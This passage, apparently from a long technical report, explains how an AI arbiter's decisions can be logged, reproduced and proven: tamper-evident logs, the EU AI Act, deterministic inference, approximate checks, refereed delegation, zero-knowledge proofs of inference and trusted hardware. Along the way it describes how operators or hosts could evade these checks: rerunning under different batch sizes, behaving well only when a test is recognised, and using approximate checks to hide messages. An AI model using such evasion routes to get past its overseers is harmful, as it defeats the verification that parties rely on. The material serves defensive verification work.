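People often choose arbitration because it is private, and the client may not want neighbours reading about the leak or the unpaid bill. The public log can therefore store a commitment to each document in place of the document itself. The witnesses don't need to read the cases to do their job. The parties keep the documents and the random values that open the commitments, so the client can later show a court one photograph and prove that the operator had logged it.

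*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of events by default and lets its users disclose them one at a time. *aiAuthZ* lets the keeper erase old contents while the chain remains verifiable, because the hashes cover short fingerprints of the contents, and the fingerprints are kept. Erasing the contents helps with privacy law, but it can also destroy evidence. The operator should keep the files at least until the time for challenging the award has passed, and the client should keep copies.

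A log of bare hashes would show the public little more than the number of cases and their dates. Public Citizen could study the National Arbitration Forum's results only because it could see who had won. The operator could publish a few facts about each case in plain text, such as which side won, what share of the claim it received and how many cases that customer had brought before. In a town with only two builders, though, these facts might identify the parties. An auditor could then more safely open the commitments in private and publish only totals.

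### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the main law on this subject. Its record-keeping rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include certain AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and AI used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. An AI arbiter offered in Europe would therefore usually fall under the rule.

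Article 12 does not require logs to be tamper-evident. It does not mention hashes, signatures, witnesses or receipts, so a log that the operator can edit could satisfy its wording. It lists some minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, but only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Zhao adds that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

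Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, tells organisations to identify their own requirements for protecting the integrity of logs. It mentions checks for tampering only as something logging can include. The draft European standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, has a clause on protecting logs, but it defines traceability under Article 12 as what lets a "competent authority or provider" verify how the system operated, which leaves out the builder and the client. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that both standards were still unfinished.

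The EU gave the delay in preparing standards as one reason for postponing the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems, which include arbiters, to 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as toys and lifts, is 2 August 2028. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A private operator that launched its arbiter in time could therefore keep running it without meeting Article 12 as long as it did not significantly change the design.

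## Making outputs reproducible

An auditor with a complete log of the $40,000 dispute can see which weights, prompt, case file and seed the operator used, and can rerun the model with them. Suppose the operator announced a verdict for the builder, but the auditor's run favours the client. The operator may have tampered with the result, but the rerun is weak evidence of that as long as the operator can plausibly reply that language models often give different answers to identical inputs.

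An arbiter is reproducible if the same weights, prompt, case file and seed give the same decision on another machine. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a closely related property. If two runs use the same model, hardware type, software, prompt and starting state for the random draws, the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens (pieces of text) must be identical to the last bit at every position both runs reach. This is stricter than requiring the same words, because scores can differ slightly without changing which token comes next. But the definition does not cover runs on different types of chip.

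Reproducibility doesn't guarantee consistency across similar cases. An arbiter could give the client the same verdict on every machine and still rule differently for a neighbour with an identical leak, because the neighbour described it in different words. Reproducibility also doesn't make a verdict correct. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of software that scores every token at zero and always outputs the same token, which is reproducible but useless.

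### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each step. Imagine one that keeps three significant digits, and use it to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

In the top line, the computer rounds each 4 away when adding it. In the bottom line, the two 4s combine into a number large enough to affect the rounding. Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens in the last digits they keep. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all tiny.

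A language model performs billions of additions for each token it writes, and the rounding errors depend on the order of those additions. The errors seldom matter, because one token usually scores well above the rest. But if "client" and "builder" are almost tied when the model names the winner, adding in a different order can change which one scores higher. This can change the ruling even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token.

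An early difference can also spread, since the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, first one at a time and then on a server handling several at once. The two outputs for a prompt commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost nothing in common. An arbiter usually states its verdict after pages of reasoning, so a near-tie over an unimportant word on the first page could change who wins.

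### How other users' requests change the answer

Models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. He showed that answers rarely vary for the reason many engineers gave, which is that the parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they finish. When he multiplied the same two tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times, every result was identical.

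He traced the problem to batching. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together, and its software picks the fastest way to do each sum for a batch of that size. In a large batch, each part of the chip can do a whole sum, but in a small one the software may split a long sum among several parts and then combine the subtotals, which changes the order of addition. The server would give the same answers if it received the same set of requests again, but no user controls what the others send.

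The client's verdict could therefore depend on how busy the server was. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that changing the number of neighbouring requests often affected the one under test, but never found that changing their text did. Batching may help explain why models in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* changed the winner at temperature zero. A dishonest operator could also exploit batching by running the case at noon and again at midnight with the agreed seed, then publishing whichever verdict it preferred.

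To measure the effect, Horace He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. He got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

His solution was to add numbers in the same order for every batch size. He used a fixed method for each of the three kinds of operation in a model that involve long sums. The hardest is attention, in which the model draws on the earlier text. Given 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might divide them into four blocks of 250 to keep the whole chip busy. He's version fixes the block size at 256, which gives three full blocks and a final block of 232, so the boundaries stay in the same places however many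 requests there are. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Using the fixed order makes the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds with the fixed order. A better attention routine cut the 55 seconds to 42. Newer software may reduce the slowdown further. According to Cankaya, the Chinese company DeepSeek built routines of this kind into its V4 model and reports very little slowdown.

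### Paying only for the requests that need it

Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, soon offered modes based on He's idea. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's version processed 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second than its ordinary mode when given thousands of requests at once. It also slowed every request even when only one had to be reproducible. With eleven requests running, the total fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

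LLM-42, their alternative, generates text quickly in ordinary batches and then checks it. At regular intervals, the software runs the model again over a fixed number of recent tokens, often 32 or 64. Because that number never changes, the sums always happen in the same order. If the check produces the same tokens, the software releases them to the user. Otherwise, it replaces the first mismatched token with the one from the check, discards everything after it and continues from there. It also replaces the intermediate results saved during the fast pass, which could otherwise carry small errors into later text.

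In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second. When every request had to be reproducible, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of the eight workloads and 6 percent slower in the other. It rewrote at most 11 percent of the tokens. Gond and colleagues measured speed only on Llama 3.1 8B, and their prototype briefly pauses all users' requests during each check.

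These savings matter to a company that serves millions of people. An arbiter with 500 cases a year could avoid batching by running each case alone. Gond and colleagues reject this as far too slow for a busy service, but it would leave the arbiter's machine partly idle for a few minutes per case.

### Mismatches in two deterministic modes

Besides varying the batch size, a server may read a long case file in one go or in chunks. It may also reuse saved work on a passage when another request begins with the same text, as every case would if the operator's instructions came first. Qin and colleagues tested whether the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang gave identical scores under four such variations. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four set-ups passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. FA3 and Triton in the table are two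 versions of the attention routine.

| Set-up, running Gemma 3 4B | Different batches | Prompt read in different chunks | Same text written or read in | Saved work reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang deterministic, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
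| SGLang deterministic, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

The figures count exact matches, so a mismatch means that at least one bit of the scores differed. Such a difference would usually leave the chosen token unchanged, and Qin and colleagues say the mismatches aren't necessarily bugs. But the mismatches show that an operator can't establish reproducibility by pointing to a setting called "deterministic".

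The operator's model writes an award one token at a time. An auditor can save time by feeding in the finished award and computing the scores for every position at once, but with most of the set-ups compared, those scores would almost never match the operator's exactly, even if the operator had done nothing wrong.

Qin and colleagues built Vosti, a program that fixes its calculation methods when it starts and never adapts them to the workload. It reuses saved work only after confirming that the earlier text is identical. The team also wrote computer-checked proofs that neither scheduling nor saved work can change a request's scores, though the proofs assume that the compiler and the chip work correctly. Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but was slower than SGLang's deterministic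 modes and the ordinary modes of both programs.

Reproducibility does not carry over from one type of chip to another. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service from Eigen Labs that offers reproducible runs for uses including dispute resolution. The outputs always matched in 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia's H100 chip, but never matched between an H100 and the older A100. Faulty memory also caused differences until the company turned on error correction. The builder's contract should therefore name the chip as well as the model and the software.

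### Predicting every bit

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, leaves the server's software alone and records the conditions under which it ran. An auditor can reproduce the scores exactly by knowing five facts:

1. the type of chip
2. the exact weights, in the compressed form that the operator used, if any
3. how the operator divided the model among several chips
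4. the versions of all the software
5. the batch size at each step

Four of these rarely change, and the fifth is one whole number per step. Most of the models Cankaya tested gave identical results when run repeatedly under fixed conditions. The exceptions were certain compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Changing one setting fixed this in the model Cankaya examined most closely.

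The auditor doesn't need the same chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four Nvidia chips. It correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values in the attention part of a small model processing 4,000 tokens of text. The program doesn't yet handle chips from other makers or the "mixture of experts" design that most leading models use.

If an auditor can predict rounding errors exactly, the errors are evidence of which chip and software version the operator used. If the operator lied about either, the errors will usually differ from the prediction. To allow this check, the operator could log a hash of one set of internal values from late in the run, and the auditor could recompute it.

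The batch size is still a problem for an arbiter because the operator controls it. The operator could run the case in batches of different sizes, choose the verdict it likes, and truthfully record the batch size that produced it. The auditor's rerun would match exactly. To prevent this, the contract can fix the batch size at one or require software whose results don't depend on batch size.

Cankaya's method is meant for operators with enormous workloads. An auditor checks a random sample of the operator's records. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya estimates that 3,200 checks a day would take roughly three server processors, or at least thirty including the extra work of imitating the chips. Sampling works less well for a small arbiter. If an operator falsified 5 of its 500 cases and an auditor reran 50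 at random, the auditor would have only about a 41 percent chance of catching any. However, 500 cases are few enough that the auditor could rerun them all.

### Checking approximately

Sometimes an auditor cannot recreate the operator's conditions, for instance because a hosting company won't disclose its software. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, devised a check that tolerates small rounding differences. Most modern software draws a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total:

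total for token i = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise, which the seed determines. An auditor with the same weights and seed computes the totals for every position in the published text. The test measure at each position is

gap = highest total − total of the published token.

If the auditor would have picked the same token, the gap is zero. Honest machines agree on more than 98 percent of tokens, and when they disagree the gap is usually small. A different model produces more and larger gaps, so the auditor averages them over many tokens and compares the average with that of machines known to be honest.

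Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models they had compressed, as a hosting company might secretly do to save money. When each weight was stored in 4 bits instead of 16, they could detect the change with near-perfect accuracy within 300 tokens, about half a page. Compressing only the model's working memory, to 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, so a short award might not be long enough. Detection was hardest when the auditor had to allow for several types of chip. In that case, the basic test failed to detect that one model's temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0.

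Such discrepancies occur in practice. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test of companies that host the open model Kimi K2. Some of the hosted versions were only 61 to 72 percent similar to the developer's own version on a rough measure of how they used software tools.

If the operator also publishes a short numerical summary of the model's internal state, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit compression. But these summaries show only that the model could have processed the text. Someone working for the operator could write an award for the builder, run it through the correct model and publish valid summaries. The seed-based test would expose this, because the model would not have chosen those words.

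Checking an output takes less computation than generating it, since the auditor already has the whole text and can process every position at once. Estimates of the saving vary widely. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times, while *VeriLLM* estimates that a check takes about 1 percent of the computation of the original run.

The tolerance is also a weakness. If honest machines can disagree on up to 2 percent of tokens, an award of 3,000 tokens may contain as many as 60 places where the operator could choose between two tokens without arousing suspicion. Five such choices allow 32 different awards, some of which may favour the builder. Cankaya raises a related objection that approximate checks leave room for hidden messages and unreported work. DiFR is therefore better at catching a cheap or faulty model than at catching an operator trying to steer one verdict.

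Some spot checks need no shared seed. Anyone can send an open model's host a question at temperature zero and check whether the host picks the top-scoring token each time. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest host could use the proper model only for temperature-zero requests. An arbiter's operator could likewise behave well only when it recognises a test, so an auditor should check real cases.

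### Settling a disagreement between two providers

In refereed delegation, two or more providers run the same task, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed the idea for ordinary programs. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted it to machine learning in *Verde*. Most of them work for Gensyn, a company that sells computing services for AI.

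Suppose the builder and the client each hire a provider to run the arbiter. The procedure would go as follows.

1. Both providers run the agreed model on the same case file with the same seed, and each sends the referee a hash of its result. If the hashes match, there is nothing to settle.
2. If they differ, each provider sends hashes of its intermediate results at a series of points in the run. The referee finds the last point at which they agree and asks for more detail about what came next, until only one step of the run is in dispute.
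3. That step consists of many operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Each provider sends a hash for every operation, covering its type, its inputs and its outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
4. If the providers disagree about which operation the model requires, the referee looks it up in the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, the referee checks it against the starting values or against an earlier output that both had accepted.
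5. If they agree about the operation and its inputs but report different outputs, the referee recomputes that operation alone and rejects the provider that got it wrong.

The hashes form a Merkle tree, so a provider cannot change its account of earlier steps once the referee has narrowed the search. Arun and colleagues estimate that recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the whole model. A referee with an ordinary computer could therefore settle a disagreement about a model too large for that computer to run.

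One honest provider is enough to guarantee the right result. This suits a dispute between two opponents, because the client doesn't need most providers to be honest and can choose one with no ties to the builder. If every provider is dishonest, the referee will accept a false result, and if they all submit the same one, it won't look for an error. Arun and colleagues add that providers who use the same data centre might fail together. The client also has to pay for the extra run. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so the computing should be cheap, but a homeowner would probably need someone to arrange it.

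Honest providers must also get identical results, or the referee would treat a rounding difference as cheating. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote routines that add numbers in the same order on different types of GPU. These routines made Llama 3.1 8B take 98 percent longer to run on an A100. A smaller Llama model took 58 percent longer on an A100 and 218 percent longer on an older, cheaper chip. The 2025 version worked only for models that fit on one GPU, which rules out many of the largest.

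Gensyn has built a product on this research. Its *Introducing Judge* presents a system in which models bet on which answer to a reasoning problem is right as evidence comes in, and an AI judge then decides. The company argues that judges based on closed services such as GPT-5 are unreliable when the stakes are high, because the services' owners can update them without notice and nobody can reproduce the judges' decisions. It names dispute resolution as a possible use of its system.

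That criticism of closed services is sound, but Gensyn sells the alternative, and its announcement gives no figures for accuracy, cost or speed. Gensyn calls Judge's decisions "cryptographically verifiable", though the guarantee depends on at least one provider being honest. Judge also relies on what Gensyn describes as a proprietary compiler, the program that translates the model into instructions for the chip. If every provider used this compiler, an error in it would give them all the same wrong result, and the referee would never step in.

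### Someone else must hold the weights

All these checks require someone other than the operator to have the model's weights. The auditor needs them for an exact rerun or an approximate check, and so does each provider in refereed delegation. The simplest solution is to use an open model, which anyone can download and compare with the hash in the contract. Whoever checks the output must also see the case file, so the builder and the client have to agree on who may read it.

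An operator that wants to keep its model private could leave a copy in escrow with an outside custodian. The custodian would check the copy against the hash in the contract when it arrived and rerun any case that a party disputed. The parties would have to trust the custodian to keep the model secret and report the results honestly, but unlike the operator, it need not depend on builders for its income. The custodian would also have to keep the right software and a working chip of the right type until awards could no longer be challenged. For a building contract, that could be several years. The chip may be hard to find by then, but a program like Cankaya's could replace it. If the operator won't let even a custodian hold the weights, the client needs a proof that works without them.

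## Proving what a secret model did

Suppose the operator in the $40,000 dispute has trained its own model and will not give the weights to anyone, even a custodian. It published a commitment to the weights before the builder and the client signed their contract. When the award arrives, the client wants to know whether the committed model wrote it. Only the operator can rerun the case, so it has to supply evidence that the client can check without trusting the operator.

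A proof of inference is evidence of this kind. The operator claims that its commitment c contains weights w for which

verdict = M(w, p, s),

where, as before, p is the prompt, s the seed and M the software. The client knows everything in this equation except w. Cryptographers call the operator the prover and the client the verifier, and they ask for three properties.

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and the operator follows the procedure, the client accepts the proof.
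- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no operator with a practical amount of computing can get the client to accept it, except with a negligible probability.
- **Zero knowledge:** the client learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true. More exactly, a program that knows only c, p, s and the verdict could produce imitation proofs that the client could not tell from real ones.

If soundness fails, the client may accept a verdict from the wrong model, and if zero knowledge fails, the proofs reveal the operator's weights.

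### Turning a model into something provable

The operator first commits to the weights. In many recent systems, it encodes them with an error-correcting code, which makes the encodings of any two different sets of weights differ in many places, and then hashes the result into a Merkle tree. A few random checks can then reveal whether the operator has switched the weights. The operator also mixes in random values so the places it opens for checking reveal nothing about the weights.

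The operator then rewrites the model to use whole numbers. A proof needs one exact answer, so this integer version sets the rounding rules in advance wherever rounding could vary between runs.

The proof also does its arithmetic modulo a prime number q, which means keeping only the remainder after division by q. This makes it possible to cheat by claiming, for example, that 3 × 4 = 5, which is true modulo 7 because 12 leaves a remainder of 5. The system must therefore show that no number in the run grows large enough to wrap around. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover that uses the prime 2,130,706,433. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about a quarter of that, so the size limits must be set carefully.

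Next the operator proves that it carried out every step correctly. For steps such as turning scores into probabilities, the system fixes a table of permitted input-output pairs, and the operator proves that every pair in its run appears in the table. Most of the work in a language model, however, is multiplication and addition, and many provers use a method called sumcheck for those steps.

### Checking a long sum with a few questions

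Take a tiny model with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 and inputs 1, 2, 2 and 3. The operator claims that

1×1 + 2×2 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 23.

The client could easily add this up, but would like a method that also works for a billion terms. Label the four positions with two binary digits, x and y. The formula 1 + 2x + y gives the weight at each position, and 1 + x + y gives the input. Their product is

g(x, y) = (1 + 2x + y)(1 + x + y),

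and the operator's claim is that g adds up to 23 over the four positions. The check goes as follows.

1. The operator adds the terms for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result as a formula in x, which is 5 + 9x + 4x². The client works out its values at x = 0 and x = 1. They are 5 and 18, which add up to 23 as claimed.
2. The client picks a random value for x, say 10, at which the formula gives 495. The operator now sends g(10, y), which is 231 + 32y + y². Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 231 and 264, which add up to 495.
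3. The client picks a random value for y, say 7, at which the new formula gives 504. The client has to confirm only that g(10, 7) is 504. The weight formula gives 28 at that point and the input formula gives 18, and 28 × 18 = 504.

The operator supplies the 28 with a proof that it agrees with the committed weights, so the client never sees the weights. The 18 depends on the output of the model's previous layer, so it becomes the next claim to check. The checking continues backwards through the layers until it reaches the prompt, which the client already has.

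If the operator had claimed 24 instead, it would have had to send a false formula, such as 5 + 10x + 4x², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 24. That formula matches the true one only at x = 0. At x = 10 it gives 505, and the operator then has to defend another false claim. Two different formulas of this type agree at no more than two points, so the chance that a lie goes undetected in each round is at most 2 divided by the number of values the client can choose from. Sable has about 2^124 such values. A sum of a billion terms needs 30 rounds, so the operator has less than one chance in 2^118 of going undetected. Solberg calculates an error of 2^−103 for the whole system.

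In practice the client doesn't need to be present. The operator gets each random value by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it cannot know the value before settling on its formula. Anyone can check the finished proof years later. Real systems that hide the weights also mask the intermediate formulas, which would otherwise reveal a little about the weights.

### From fifteen minutes to a few seconds

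A proof takes far longer to produce than the verdict. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on large whole numbers. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. When Solberg ran 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters, the record contained about 600 billion values and required 700 billion table lookups.

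zkLLM, an early proof system for large language models, appeared in 2024 and could handle a model with 13 billion parameters. According to Xia and colleagues, one pass over a 2,048-token prompt took 803 seconds to prove on a single A100 chip, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Each pass yields the scores for one new token, so proving a 500-token award one pass at a time would have taken more than four days.

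In March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues wrote in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that full proofs for machine learning models still appeared infeasible. Two systems released that November, FlashProve and Sable, have made such proofs feasible for some uses.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve on 2 November 2026. The company's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from universities and StarkWare, which works on cryptographic proofs. They wanted users to be able to detect when a routing service secretly substitutes a cheaper model or an attacker tampers with the output.

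The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token, so the prover has to work on only those. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A single H100 chip then proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 to 21 seconds without the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that an earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

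The proof still takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The speed also depends on proving 24 requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives a rate of 17 tokens a second for one request alone, so a full 1,024-token request would take about a minute. An arbiter with one or two cases a day could easily wait that long.

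The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs, to show that the FlashProve protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast verifier, written in C++, agreed with the slow one on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

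Nobody has formally verified the prover program. An error in it could not make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights or prevent an honest operator from producing a proof. Prover errors therefore matter more to the operator than to the client, who depends mainly on the verifier.

Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". For an arbiter, the most obvious limit is that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time. That is roughly 750 words, which is probably shorter than the builder's contract alone.

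Outsiders can examine FlashProve because Anthropic published the code. The company Attestable has reported proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* objected that, as of 12 August, the company had neither named its proof system nor released anything that would let others repeat the test. A client would have little reason to accept a proof from a system whose soundness only its maker could review.

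### Sable

Solberg works at MoonMath.ai, which released Sable in the same month. Sable's proofs work for much longer texts and cover more of what the model did, but they do not keep the weights secret.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, about 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
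| What one proof covers | By default, one top-scoring token | The whole reply, including where it stops |
| Random sampling | Not checked | Checked against a fixed seed |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Speed on one GPU | About 111 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 111 to 500 MB |
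| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
| Protocol proved in Lean | Yes | No |

The speeds come from different models and chips, and each team compared its proving time with a different way of running the model, so neither row shows which system is more efficient. The description of what FlashProve's proofs cover comes from Solberg, who has a competing system to promote. But in the same paper, Solberg credits FlashProve with smaller proofs, larger models and better-verified mathematics.

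Sable is cheap enough for an arbiter to use. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. At the same rate, a 16,384-token case would cost about 28 cents, and proving all eleven runs of a majority vote would cost about $3.

Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely. An arbiter with 500 cases a year would need 40 years to issue that many, but an operator that also sells the same model for other purposes could reach that number quickly. Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public, and for auditors who can handle the large files.

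With public weights, the client could also have someone rerun the case. But a rerun takes a large GPU and a copy of the model, while one core of an ordinary processor can check a Sable proof.

### Checking only part of the work

FlashProve and Sable both require an operator to use an integer version of its model. *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal by independent researcher Liang Song, instead lets the operator run its ordinary software unchanged. The software records values from the run, and the operator later proves that a random sample of the calculations is correct to within normal rounding error. The operator commits to its prompt as well as its weights, so it could keep the prompt secret and still prove that it used the same one in every case.

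Checking only random samples saves work but means tolerating some errors. By default, *FlashProve-Next* accepts a reply even if just under half of the computation, or just under half of the tokens, breaks the rules. Each group of checks contains 105 random samples. If half the work were wrong, the chance of all 105 missing the errors would be 1 in 2^105, so the errors would be very unlikely to get through even if the operator retried the proof 2^64 times. Lowering the tolerance to 10 percent takes 691 samples per group and about 6.6 times as much work.

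Those settings suit a customer who fears getting a cheap model, because a cheap model gets most of the calculation wrong. But an operator that wants the builder to win may need to change only one word. If the operator alters one token in a 3,000-token award and 105 checks fall at random on the award's tokens, the chance of finding the change is about 3.4 percent. The operator could also keep retrying until the checks missed it. Song acknowledges that the system does not protect against small changes to the output or the sampling.

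The proposal is also at an early stage. Its latest version took about 450 seconds to prove a run of a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the proof that this version hides the weights is unfinished.

Anchuri and colleagues propose a quicker spot check that takes milliseconds. The operator commits to every intermediate value in a run. The client picks one value from the output, recomputes it from the values that fed into it, then picks one of those at random and continues this way back to the prompt. Following a whole path caught every substitute that behaved very differently from the right model. Checking isolated values did not work well, because the differences between two models tended to appear only in the later layers. But the path check reveals some of the weights, and it might miss a copy of the arbiter retrained to favour builders slightly.

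### Whether the operator can still pick the verdict

If the arbiter samples its words at random and the proof does not cover the random seed, the operator can run the case several times, choose the award it likes best, and prove that the model produced it.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but by default a FlashProve proof covers only one token. If the operator proves only the word "builder" at the end of the award, the proof shows that the model would write "builder" after the preceding reasoning. An employee could have written that reasoning to lead to that word.

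The operator could instead prove every token separately. For an award of 200 tokens, this would take about half an hour on one H100. The client would receive 3.8 gigabytes of proofs and need about an hour to check them. The operator could not choose any of the words, but the prompt would be limited to about 800 tokens. Alternatively, the model could name the winner in its first word and give its reasons afterwards, so that one proof would settle who won. But models often answer hard questions better if they reason first.

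FlashProve also has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply, but Solberg points out that a token can pass without having scored highest. If "builder" and "client" both pass where the verdict is decided, the operator can prove either verdict.

An operator could also cut an award short. Suppose the model wrote that the client owes $40,000, less $6,000 for repairs to the roof. A version that stops after "$40,000" would still pass FlashProve's check as a shorter reply. The contract can prevent this by requiring every award to end with a fixed closing line.

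Sable avoids these problems by proving the whole reply, the point where it stops, and the use of a given seed. If the builder, the client and a public beacon produced the seed together, the operator would have nothing left to choose once the case file closed. An arbiter with secret weights would ideally combine Sable's coverage with FlashProve's secrecy. Solberg plans to add zero knowledge to Sable by proving that a verifier accepted the original proof, but has built only parts of this.

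### Whether the integer version would rule the same way

A proof about the integer version of a model does not show what the original would have decided. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top-scoring token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard collection of Wikipedia text. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the original at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another.

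At such rates, the two versions would almost never write the same award word for word. Most differences would probably be harmless, such as "roof leak" in place of "leaking roof". On general knowledge and school mathematics tests, Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. Solberg notes that FlashProve's developers ran no such tests.

Two versions of a model can have similar scores but decide individual disputes differently. If the integer version turned five of every hundred builder wins into losses and the same number of losses into wins, its overall record would not change, but ten disputes would end differently. Close cases would be the most likely to change. None of these tests measured how often the winner of a dispute would change.

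The parties can avoid the problem by naming the integer version in their contract as the arbiter, so the original's output no longer matters to them. But anyone who tests the arbiter for accuracy or bias must test the integer version too, because good results for the original may not hold for it.

*FlashProve-Next* points out that if an operator decided cases with the original model and used the integer version only for proofs, the two would sometimes disagree. An honest operator would then have no proof to offer, and the client could not tell this apart from cheating.

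### Asking the chip instead

Trusted hardware offers a kind of evidence that takes less computation. Some processors and GPUs can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. This signed statement is called an attestation. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in the contract.

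The attestation can cover the whole process if the attested program loads the weights, checks them against the commitment, applies the agreed seed and signs the award. This can work for a long case file and for the operator's original model, without needing an integer version. The model also runs at close to its normal speed, while a proof multiplies the work dozens of times. Bicakci's design for scoring grant proposals uses this kind of hardware.

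The drawback is that the client must trust the chip maker. *FlashProve-Next* lists what the client has to trust, including the maker's master keys and built-in software, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through timing or power use, for example. An operator that extracted a signing key could sign an attestation for a program it never ran, and the client would see nothing wrong with it.

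Researchers reported attacks on several makers' protected hardware in 2025 and 2026. In some attacks, a person with access to the server attached inexpensive equipment to its memory and recovered secret keys. Makers do not always promise to prevent such attacks. For example, noze notes that Nvidia's declared protection for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion may be acceptable to a company that rents a machine in a well-guarded data centre and wants protection from other customers. It is more serious for the client in the $40,000 dispute, because the operator may keep the machine in its own office.

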